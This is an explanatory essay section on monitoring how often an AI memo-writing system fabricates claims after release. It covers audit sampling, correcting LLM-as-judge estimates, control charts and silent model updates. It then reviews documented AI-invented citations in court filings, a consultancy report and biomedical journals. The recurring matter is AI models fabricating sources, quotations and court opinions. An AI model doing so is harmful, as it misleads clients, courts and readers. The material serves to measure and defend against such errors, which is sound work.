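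The problem persists across the industry despite the improvement from o3 to GPT-5. In one test in *MIRAGE* (2026), most models confidently answered questions about absent images 90–100% of the time. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found rates of 57–75% among 14 models when the image was blank, noisy or unrelated to the question. A separate program that compared the image with the question before releasing the answer cut the rate to 7.5%.

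For the memo firm, a missing file is worse than an ordinary fabrication because it can affect every claim in a memo. If 1% of its 1,000 memos lacked their main source, a model that behaved like o3 would invent about nine whole memos a month, and a model that behaved like GPT-5 would invent about one. Software can prevent nearly all of these by checking that the file exists, contains readable text and has the expected number of pages before it calls the model, and stopping the run if any check fails.

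A wrong file is harder to detect than a missing one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the rate of answers based on invalid images from 45–88%, depending on the model, to 3–18%, and to zero for blank images. The remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that didn't match the question, and the models also began to refuse some valid images. The firm's equivalent is last year's edition of the industry report, which has plenty of text and a normal number of pages, so software has to compare its title, publisher and date with those in the request to catch it. Hetzscholdt's essay also suggests that systems report what they read, so that a reviewer who sees "12 of 60 pages" beside a summary knows to send it back.

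## Monitoring the rate after release

After the source check and the review gate, about 176 of the memo firm's 20,000 monthly claims are still fabricated, a residual rate of 0.88%. The firm calculated this from the fabrication rate and the detection rates of the software and the reviewers. All three rates can change after launch, even if the firm changes nothing.

### Why a rate measured at launch doesn't last

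If clients in the earlier example start ordering 200 memos a month on obscure subjects instead of 100, the overall fabrication rate rises from 2% to 3% with the same model, because it fabricates 1% of claims on familiar subjects and 11% on obscure ones. Sources can also change. For example, a publisher might put its reports behind a paywall, leaving the model with only the abstracts to cite.

The model may also change without notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies disclose about changes to the models they rent out. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but customers can also use a general name that points to whichever version is current. Only two publish a list of which version each name refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they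 use is the one in the published safety tests. The memo firm should ask for a dated version, though the supplier could still change the filters or hidden instructions around it.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes from outside in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. Sudden shifts suggested 37 changes, or about one per service every 14 months, with none among OpenAI's 19 services. No supplier confirmed a change, and the test can't show whether the answers got worse. It costs only about 14 cents a year per service, so if the firm's supplier reveals token probabilities, the firm could use it to decide when to run a more expensive test.

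Ordinary monitoring software won't detect a rise in fabrication. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that tools tracking only error messages and response times can't detect a decline in quality. An output that cites an invented survey doesn't trigger an error message, so someone has to check its claims.

### The audit sample

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held with outside experts and federal agencies. Participants reported that monitoring lacks trusted standards and good data on which outputs are correct. The memo firm can produce its own data with an audit sample, a random selection of released claims that auditors check thoroughly.

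Software should pick the claims, because people tend to pick the ones that look interesting. The auditor, who does not know whether a claim was flagged earlier, opens each source, repeats each calculation and searches for any source that seems not to exist. Suppose this takes 15 minutes and costs $15 per claim, three times as much as a review at the gate.

The firm should audit single claims from many memos instead of every claim in a few. Fifteen whole memos also contain 300 claims, but if one memo in ten covers an obscure subject, there is a 21% chance that none of the 15 does.

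The auditors should record the task and the stakes for each claim, because the overall fabrication rate can be low even when the rate in one category is high. *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports hallucination rates from 5.85% to 46.90% across eight areas of application. The firm should also record how each fabricated claim got through. Of the 176 remaining fabrications, the software missed 80, and the reviewers approved 96 that it had flagged. An audit of only the claims that the software passed would therefore miss more than half of the fabrications.

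Auditors make mistakes too. *Dual Optimal* (2026) describes an audit of a generated dataset after filtering, in which a language model reported more failures than a human annotator on all nine criteria. The paper concludes that the model was oversensitive, but the rates would also look like this if the human had missed failures. A second person could settle this by checking the items where the model and the annotator disagreed.

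### How many claims to check

If auditors find no fabrications in n randomly chosen claims, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If auditors find no fabrications in a sample of 300 claims, the upper bound on the fabrication rate is about 1%, so a clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks. At the firm's actual residual rate of 0.88%, auditors would find no fabrications in about 7% of samples of that size.

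| Fabrications found in 300 claims | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

Estimating a rate precisely takes far more work. To estimate a rate p to within a margin e with 95% confidence, the firm needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For a rate of 0.88% and a margin of 0.3 percentage points, n is about 3,700, and a sample of that size would cost $55,500. The firm could reduce the sample to about 2,500 by taking a fifth of it from claims that the software flagged and reviewers approved, then weighting the results by the size of each group. Those claims make up 5% of the total, but about 9% of them are fabricated.

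If the firm splits the results by category, each category needs enough claims of its own. Dividing a clean sample of 300 claims equally among six kinds of task gives an upper bound of about 5.8% for each.

### Correcting an automatic auditor

Software could audit every claim, but the share it flags isn't the fabrication rate. The firm's source check flags 6.5% of draft claims when only 2% are fabricated. The earlier formula for the share of outputs escalated also gives the flagged share, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves it for the true rate. The result is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

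True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, or 95% for the firm's check. The true rate is therefore (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%.

The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 6% but the firm believes it is 5%, the software will flag about 7.5% of claims and the formula will give 3.3% instead of 2%.

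People therefore have to label some claims to measure the auditor's errors, and the firm may do better to use those labels directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the flagged share and the error rates. The paper finds that a corrected judge is most useful when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges tested on comparisons between chatbots gave more precise results than human labels alone, though one judge did on another benchmark. The paper's method implies that 1,000 human labels would let the firm's automatic auditor estimate the 2% rate to within about 1.9 percentage points. The same labels used alone would estimate it to within about 0.9 points.

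The error rates also have to be measured on the kind of claims under audit. If the firm ran the same source check on its released claims, the check would flag about 5.4% of them, and the formula would give a residual rate of 0.6% instead of 0.9%. This is because the formula would use a detection rate of 80%, but the check has already missed 80 of the remaining 176 fabrications, so its detection rate on released claims is about 55%.

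A new writing model can have a similar effect. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the correction's denominator, detection rate + specificity − 1, for a judge marking answers to biology questions. It was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Small values make the correction unstable, and Fiedler found that using one model's error rates for both could make the better model look like the worse one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of peer-review comments and used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs, acknowledging that this assumes the rates are the same across all of them.

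### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference offers another way to combine a few human labels with many machine labels. It starts with the machine's result for all claims and corrects it by the average difference between the human and machine labels in a random sample:

Estimate = flagged share of all claims + (fabricated share of sample − flagged share of sample)

Suppose people check 1,000 draft claims and find 18 fabrications, or 1.8%. The software flags 6.0% of the same claims and 6.5% of all claims. The estimated fabrication rate for all claims is then 6.5 + (1.8 − 6.0), or 2.3%. It is higher than 1.8% because the sample seems to contain slightly fewer suspicious claims than the full set.

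For the memo firm, this basic version is less precise than the human labels alone, because most of the software's flags are false alarms. PPI++, a refinement that Fiedler also tested, gives the machine labels a weight λ:

Estimate = fabricated share of sample + λ × (flagged share of all claims − flagged share of sample)

The basic version sets λ to 1, and setting λ to 0 leaves the software out. The best value for the firm is about 0.23, which gives an estimate of 1.9%. The 1,000 human labels are then as informative as about 1,200 would be on their own. This gain is modest, but it takes little extra work if the software already runs on every claim.

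*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies a filtered version of the method to human votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The machine labels came from GPT-5.2 and agreed with the human votes only 68.34% of the time, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict where the two would agree.

Prediction-powered inference needs fresh human labels. Lee and colleagues show that its basic version becomes biased if the true rate has changed since people labelled the sample. If the firm's fabrication rate rose from 2% to 4%, using the old labels would give an estimate of 3.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 4% if the software's error rates hadn't changed.

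### Noticing a change

The firm's monthly results will vary even if the true rate doesn't. A control chart plots them against a limit that chance alone should rarely exceed, usually

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the normal rate and n is the size of each sample. For a sample of 300 claims and a normal rate of 0.88%, the limit is about 2.5%, so the firm should investigate if auditors find eight or more fabrications. A count that high would occur by chance in only about 0.6% of months, but the chart would be slow to reveal a real problem.

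| Claims audited each month | Cost | Fabrications that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm in a month if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $4,500 | 8 | 16% |
| 1,000 | $15,000 | 18 | about 50% |
| 3,700 | $55,500 | 50 | 97% |

With 300 claims a month, the firm would take about six months on average to notice that the rate had doubled. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest for tracking model changes, can reveal small, lasting increases sooner. The firm might subtract four from each month's count of fabrications, add the result to a running total that never falls below zero, and investigate when the total reaches six. Four months with 5, 6, 5 and 7 fabrications would bring the total to seven, although no month reached the limit of eight.

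The firm can also chart the share of draft claims that its software flags. With 20,000 claims a month, the alarm limit is only about half a percentage point above the usual 6.5%. If the fabrication rate doubled to 4%, the flagged share would rise to 8% and trigger an alarm in the first month. The rise could come from more fabrications or from more accurate claims being flagged by mistake, so an alarm is a reason for a larger audit. The limit should be somewhat higher if fabrications cluster in certain memos.

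### Borrowing rules from factories

Factories often inspect a sample from each batch and use the result to accept or reject the whole batch. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, an inspector switches to stricter limits if two of any five consecutive batches fail, and returns to the normal limits after five in a row pass. If five batches fail under the stricter limits, inspection stops until the supplier improves the process. After a long run of passes, the inspector can use smaller samples, but only while production is steady.

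The memo firm could copy the basic idea by auditing more after a bad result and less after a clean run. But it should count claims rather than batches. Five clean batches of 60 claims amount to one clean sample of 300, which is still consistent with a fabrication rate of up to 1%.

Other parts of the method transfer poorly. Bolts in a batch come from the same machine and have the same specification, but memos cover different subjects, so a clean record on heat pumps is weak evidence about memos on battery chemistry. A gauge measures a bolt in seconds, but an auditor may search for 15 minutes and still be unsure whether a survey exists. A supplier can also replace the firm's model overnight, which would be like replacing the factory's machines without telling the inspector. The firm should return to normal auditing after any known or suspected model change, however good its record.

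### Signals that can mislead

The override rate, the share of claims that reviewers reject or change, takes almost no effort to collect. Alien Brain Trust's *Reducing AI Hallucination Risk in Production Systems*, a practitioner's blog post, warns that a rate close to zero may mean either that the model is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking properly. A fall from one moderate rate to another is ambiguous in the same way. The firm's reviewers normally reject 224 of 1,300 flagged claims, or 17%. The table shows two ways this rate could fall by about half.

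| | A better model | Less careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims before checks | 200 | 400 |
| Reviewers' detection rate | 70% | 35% |
| Claims rejected | 112 of 1,150 | 112 of 1,300 |
| Override rate | 10% | 9% |
| Fabricated claims released | 88 | 288 |

Planted errors can help distinguish the two cases, but they overstate the reviewers' catch rate if they are easier to spot than real fabrications. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors and reject 224 real fabrications, the firm would infer that they missed about 25. If they actually catch only 70% of real fabrications, they missed 96. The catch rate also doesn't account for the 80 fabrications that never reached the reviewers.

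If clients noticed and reported 2% of the 176 fabrications, the firm would receive three or four complaints a month, too few to reveal a trend. Complaints could also fall because clients had stopped reading closely or had left. A participant in the workshops that Rao, Keller and colleagues describe was similarly concerned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The firm should still investigate every complaint, since a client who knows the industry may recognise a fabrication that the auditors missed.

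### What to do after a bad reading

Workshop participants also said that it was often unclear what to do after monitoring revealed an anomaly. The firm should therefore decide in advance who can stop releases and who will contact clients. If an audit finds even one fabrication, the firm should correct the memo that contains it, even if the audit is otherwise normal.

Suppose auditors find nine fabrications among 300 claims, and eight of them are in memos written since the supplier updated its model. The firm stops releasing memos from that version, and either returns to the previous version or has analysts write the urgent memos. It can continue any work that the problem can't have affected.

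Next, the firm traces the affected memos. This requires a log of the model version, sources and checks behind each memo, and the records that link each claim to later claims based on it. If the firm can't tell when the problem began, it has to go back to the last audit that gives good evidence of a normal rate.

If the model wrote 600 memos after the update, rechecking all 12,000 claims at $5 each would cost $60,000. The firm can use the expected-loss rule to choose which claims to recheck. With 3% of claims fabricated and reviewers who catch 70% of those, rechecking a claim is worthwhile if a correction could still prevent a loss of more than about $240. The firm should start with memos that clients are about to act on.

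The memo firm can't retrieve a figure that a client has copied into a presentation, so its correction notice should quote the false claim, state whether there is a correct figure, and ask the client to pass the correction on. If a memo's conclusion depends on the false claim, the firm should withdraw the whole memo. The firm also has to correct its archive, or another model may find the claim there.

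The repair depends on the cause. Pesaranghader and Li point out that retraining a model is an inefficient way to fix outdated information when retrieval could supply current facts. After a repair, the firm should test the system on the cases that failed and on new ones. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a model update until it meets set standards.

*RADE* (2026) suggests comparing two versions by how often they respond differently in type to the same request, such as when one answers and the other abstains. This measure would miss a change from a real survey to an invented one, because both are answers, so the firm also has to score the content. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends first comparing two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference. In its experiment, a single overall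 score would have missed a change that affected only some kinds of behaviour.

### When to relax the controls

If models keep improving, human review may no longer be worth its cost for some claims. At a fabrication rate of 0.1%, reviewers would remove only about 11 fabrications a month, at roughly $450 each. The firm should then stop reviewing claims with $50 or $300 at stake, but keep reviewing flagged claims with $1,000 at stake. It could also keep using lookups that cost a few cents for almost everything.

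The firm should decide whether to remove checks based on the fabrication rate before checks, which it can estimate by auditing some drafts. The rate after checks may be low only because the checks work. If the firm removed the source check and the gate because the rate after checks was 0.88%, the rate would return to 2%.

Showing that the rate has fallen below 0.1% would also take roughly 3,000 clean checks, at a cost of $45,000. The firm could combine ten clean monthly samples of 300, but only if the model and the mix of work stayed the same throughout. It could relax the controls sooner for low-stakes claims, because it needs less certainty when an error costs $50.

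## What got through in courts, consultancies and journals

The memo firm's detection rates are assumptions, and most of the relevant experiments tested one check at a time. Documented failures are evidence about whole workflows. An invented court case that reaches a judge has passed every check applied by the people who filed it, and the inquiry that follows often establishes which checks they lacked, which they skipped and which didn't work.

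### Three court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. They and their firm had to pay $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of promptly correcting the record.

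The judge attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, at first imported the fake opinion's full text, so for a few days a search of either could have returned it. Both then replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer. Only one other court has cited the fake case since, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer for similar conduct.

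In the High Court case *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a trainee barrister drafted a homelessness claim for a London law centre and cited five cases that didn't exist. One had a real citation number, which belonged to a case about a charity's business rates, so checking only that the number existed wouldn't have caught the error. The barrister said nobody checked her written work, though her chambers disputed that she had lacked supervision. The law centre, an overstretched charity, didn't check barristers' citations because it hadn't occurred to its staff that a barrister would cite a nonexistent case.

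The council's solicitor looked for the five cases and couldn't find them. The law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies, but then sent the council a reply she had drafted, in which she dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and required referrals to their regulators. The law centre now tells its staff to check every citation a barrister supplies. The High Court also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures against the misuse of AI, and warned that it would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

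The court never established that AI produced the citations. The barrister denied using it, and later suggested that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising. The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because the facts would have been hard to settle in a summary hearing. Looking up the case names would have exposed the fakes whether or not AI produced them.

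Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, required far more checks. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, describes a letter the firm sent to a New York judge on 18 April 2026 about an emergency motion it had filed nine days earlier. Its lawyers had to complete AI training and independently check every citation AI generated. The lawyers on this motion didn't follow the policy, and the firm's ordinary citation review missed the errors, which opposing counsel found. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. The errors include quotations that don't appear in the cited cases and some mistakes the firm attributed to people.

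Afterwards the firm reviewed all its filings in the case again and found only clerical errors beyond those it had already identified. It also told the judge that it was considering improvements to its training and review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). More training seems unlikely to help much, since the firm already trained lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Lawyers could skip that check, so a more direct fix would be for the firm to refuse to file a document until someone had recorded opening each cited case.

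In all three cases, the opposing side challenged the citations. Litigation is unusual because each side pays someone to look for faults in the other's documents. Clients of the memo firm have no such opponent, so the firm's fabrications could go unnoticed for much longer.

### What the court database counts

Charlotin's database listed 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 for all of 2025, according to Legal Reader. By 10 October 2026, it listed 1,492 US cases and 2,184 worldwide, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data.

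Charlotin's database is growing fast, but no longer at an increasing pace. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave its worldwide total as 712 at the end of December 2025, and Charlotin's page showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The database grew by about 5.3 cases a day between those dates and about 5.0 a day from mid-May to October. These rates depend on how quickly Charlotin finds and adds cases, so they are a rough guide to how often courts encounter the problem.

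An entry normally means that a court found, or implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. Many entries are warnings rather than punishments. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases are more informative about workflows, because a person acting alone usually has nobody else to check the filing. Vaquill AI counts 14 entries involving US lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

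Other counts differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

Courts often don't know which tool produced the errors. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as implied or unidentified. Among the 117 that name one, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel. Many of these products retrieve real cases before answering, but UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% for leading legal research tools. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also found Grammarly, a writing assistant often used for proofreading, among the tools in the database. A law firm that banned only ChatGPT would therefore still be exposed to errors from other tools.

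Knowing which kinds of error occur is more useful for choosing checks. LawDistrict, a legal website, classified 3,609 errors in court filings, and Legal Reader reports the results.

| Error | Share | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | A lookup of the name and number together |
| The case is real but misdescribed | 26% | Reading the case |
| The quotation isn't in the case | 20% | A text search of the case |

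Software could catch 73% of these errors without interpreting any case. But the table covers only errors that somebody noticed. An opponent can often discover in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to see that a brief misdescribes it, so misdescriptions probably make up more than 26% of the errors that lawyers file.

### Sanctions and court rules

Cases have kept rising despite publicity and fines. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) used the database to count 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July. Sanctions may still have prevented some cases, since far more people now use AI to write court documents.

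Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a New York judge demanded that a lawyer explain false citations in a motion. The lawyer's reply appeared to be AI-generated and contained another false citation. He then submitted a further brief with more of them. The judge eventually entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost the case because the lawyer had not checked his citations.

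Langham's figures suggest that courts have been fining a smaller share of offenders, even though Langham describes a crackdown. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and 58 of the 668 in 2026 (9%), though some of the later cases may still lead to fines. For US lawyers who had to pay, the median was $3,000 and the maximum about $110,000, including awards of legal fees. Judges also disagree about how to respond to the offence. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a federal appeals court reminded one lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for the same brief.

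Several courts have linked the penalty to how the lawyer responded after someone noticed the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. This encourages lawyers to admit errors quickly, which limits the damage, but gives them little reason to check more before filing.

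Some courts have changed their rules. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered a certification rule about AI but declined to adopt it. A certificate makes responsibility clear, but a lawyer who ignores a firm's policy could also sign one without checking anything. It is too early to judge Florida's rule. Comparing randomly chosen filings from before and after the change would give better evidence than counting scandals.

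Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Shay Elbaum's proposal to require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. This would force people to look for the case, a step most of them skipped. The lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies, though, so the court would also need to know that a copy came from a legal database or another court.

### A refund and some allegations

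Consultancies sell documents much like the memo firm's. In 2025, Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the federal employment department on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a judge.

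Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Unlike the original, the corrected version disclosed that the team had used a generative AI system. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's acceptance of the report stopped the errors before publication. Outsiders can't tell whether someone skipped a check or did it badly, because no judge questioned the people involved, as the courts did in *Ayinde*. The disclosure and the refund don't show whether Deloitte now checks references differently.

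GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, has made allegations about reports by EY Canada and KPMG. These deserve less weight than Deloitte's admission because GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and a reference that its software can't find may still be real. Until the firm confirms the error or someone independent searches for the source, each allegation is a reason to check, like a flag from the memo firm's automatic check.

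### Invented references in journals

Scientific papers allow a much larger test, because software can look up millions of their references. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta et al., 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports an audit of open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication. The 2.47 million papers had 126 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The team checked 97.1 million of these and identified 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers.

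Their software compared references with four databases and used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences, such as an abbreviated title. This step had to be extremely accurate, because wrongly flagging just one real reference in 24,000 would have produced about 4,046 flags even if no reference was fabricated.

The share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The audit is also quoted as finding a rise from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers. One paper in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, so the higher figure probably counts fabricated references rather than papers. Affected papers had an average of 1.44 fabricated references over the whole period,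 and at that rate 36 papers would contain about 52.

Practical Neurology lists the audit's caveats. The audit didn't cover papers outside the open-access collection or references without a PubMed identifier, the number that the US biomedical index gives each paper. The team estimated how many of its flags were right but not how many fabrications it missed. It also couldn't determine the cause, which might be AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills (businesses that sell fake research).

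In the preprint *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a far higher rate. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. For titles they couldn't match, they used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, then searched again. That left about 1.5% of references unmatched before a final search of Google Scholar.

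Some references in papers from before ChatGPT also had no match, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier unmatched rate as a baseline and attributed the increase since then to hallucination.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical journal papers | 2.47 million | About 375,000, a 10% sample |
| References covered | Only those with a PubMed identifier | With or without an identifier |
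| What they count | Individual references with no matching publication | The rise in unmatched references above the baseline |
| Period for the rate | January 2023 to February 2026 | August 2025 |
| Fabricated share of references | 0.004% | 0.27% |

Timing explains part of the gap, since fabrication increased over the three years. If affected papers in 2025 had the average number of fabricated references, Topaz and colleagues' rate for that year would be about 0.008%, still less than a thirtieth of the preprint's.

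The audit excluded references without identifiers, which probably explains much of the rest. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could presumably examine an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, but their method can't show that any particular reference is fabricated. They also assumed that ordinary mismatches stayed about as common as before. If authors had begun to cite more obscure sources for unrelated reasons, the method would have counted some of those citations as hallucinations.

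There is some evidence that AI caused much of the increase. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI use and in fields where such wording was more common. The *Lancet* figure is best treated as a minimum, and the preprint's as less certain but probably closer to the true rate.

### What journals caught and what they left

Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Authors, editors and reviewers together had therefore removed only about 15%, compared with the 70% detection rate that the memo firm assumes for its reviewers. Peer reviewers mainly judge the research, and journals don't normally ask them to open every reference. The figure covers only published papers, so it leaves out any bad papers that journals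 rejected.

Moderators at arXiv, a large preprint server, did slightly better without trying to check references. The manuscripts they rejected had a hallucination rate 4.5 times that of the ones they accepted, presumably because careless authors make other mistakes too. Still, an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references got past them.

Most of the affected papers look normal apart from a few references, so editors can't rely on recognising them at a glance. Among biomedical journal papers, the share with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.4 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.02 points.

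Topaz told ThePrint that journals had not corrected 98.4% of the papers the audit flagged. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for papers that don't seem to exist, created because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up such a reference may take the entry as confirmation that the paper is real. The researchers' method accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed fabrications that had already spread.

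A commentary on the audit recommends that journals check references automatically when authors submit a paper, and screen the papers they have already published. Kim and colleagues' best reference checker caught 99% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real references. Suppose a journal used it on 1,000 papers with 51 references each, the average in the preprint's biomedical sample, and 0.27% of the references were fabricated. The checker would catch about 136 of the 138 fabrications but also flag about 1,880 real references, or roughly two per paper. Only 7% of the flags would be right. Reviewing them all would be a heavy burden for an editor, but authors could easily settle the flags on their own papers by supplying links to the sources.

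Those are best-case figures for the checker, and it wouldn't catch citations of real papers that don't support the claims attached to them. Zhao and colleagues believe such citations are more common than citations of invented papers.

The Decoder reports that preprint platforms such as arXiv have also introduced initial sanctions for AI-related errors. If the sanctions work, the share of unmatched references on arXiv should fall relative to servers without them. Researchers could test this with the method in the preprint.

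### What incident counts leave out

A court database records only the failures that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. The number of recorded cases can rise because lawyers file more fabrications or because opponents and judges get better at finding them. Both have probably happened since 2023, now that a strange citation makes people suspect AI.

Nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and litigants write with AI, so the database can't provide a failure rate. Wilbur cites a survey in which 63% of lawyers said they had used AI at work and 12% said they used it regularly, but this doesn't measure how many filings they used it for or how they used it. The journal studies are more useful for estimating a rate because they examined all the references in a defined set of papers. A court could similarly check every citation in a random sample of filings.

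The database also omits invented cases that lawyers caught before filing. Suppose opponents and judges notice 60% of the filings that contain an invented case. If lawyers draft 500 such filings and check none of them, 300 become public. The same number become public if lawyers draft 10,000 and their checks stop 95% of them. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of public cases whether the profession's checks are excellent or nonexistent.

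Sullivan & Cromwell's failure therefore doesn't show that citation review is useless, since nobody outside the firm knows how many errors its reviewers have caught. Oliver Roberts, a commentator on legal technology, has proposed that courts report all AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would make the count of failures more complete, but organisations would still have to keep their own records of the errors they catch. The memo firm will have such a record if it logs the 224 fabrications that its reviewers reject each month before the analysts delete them.
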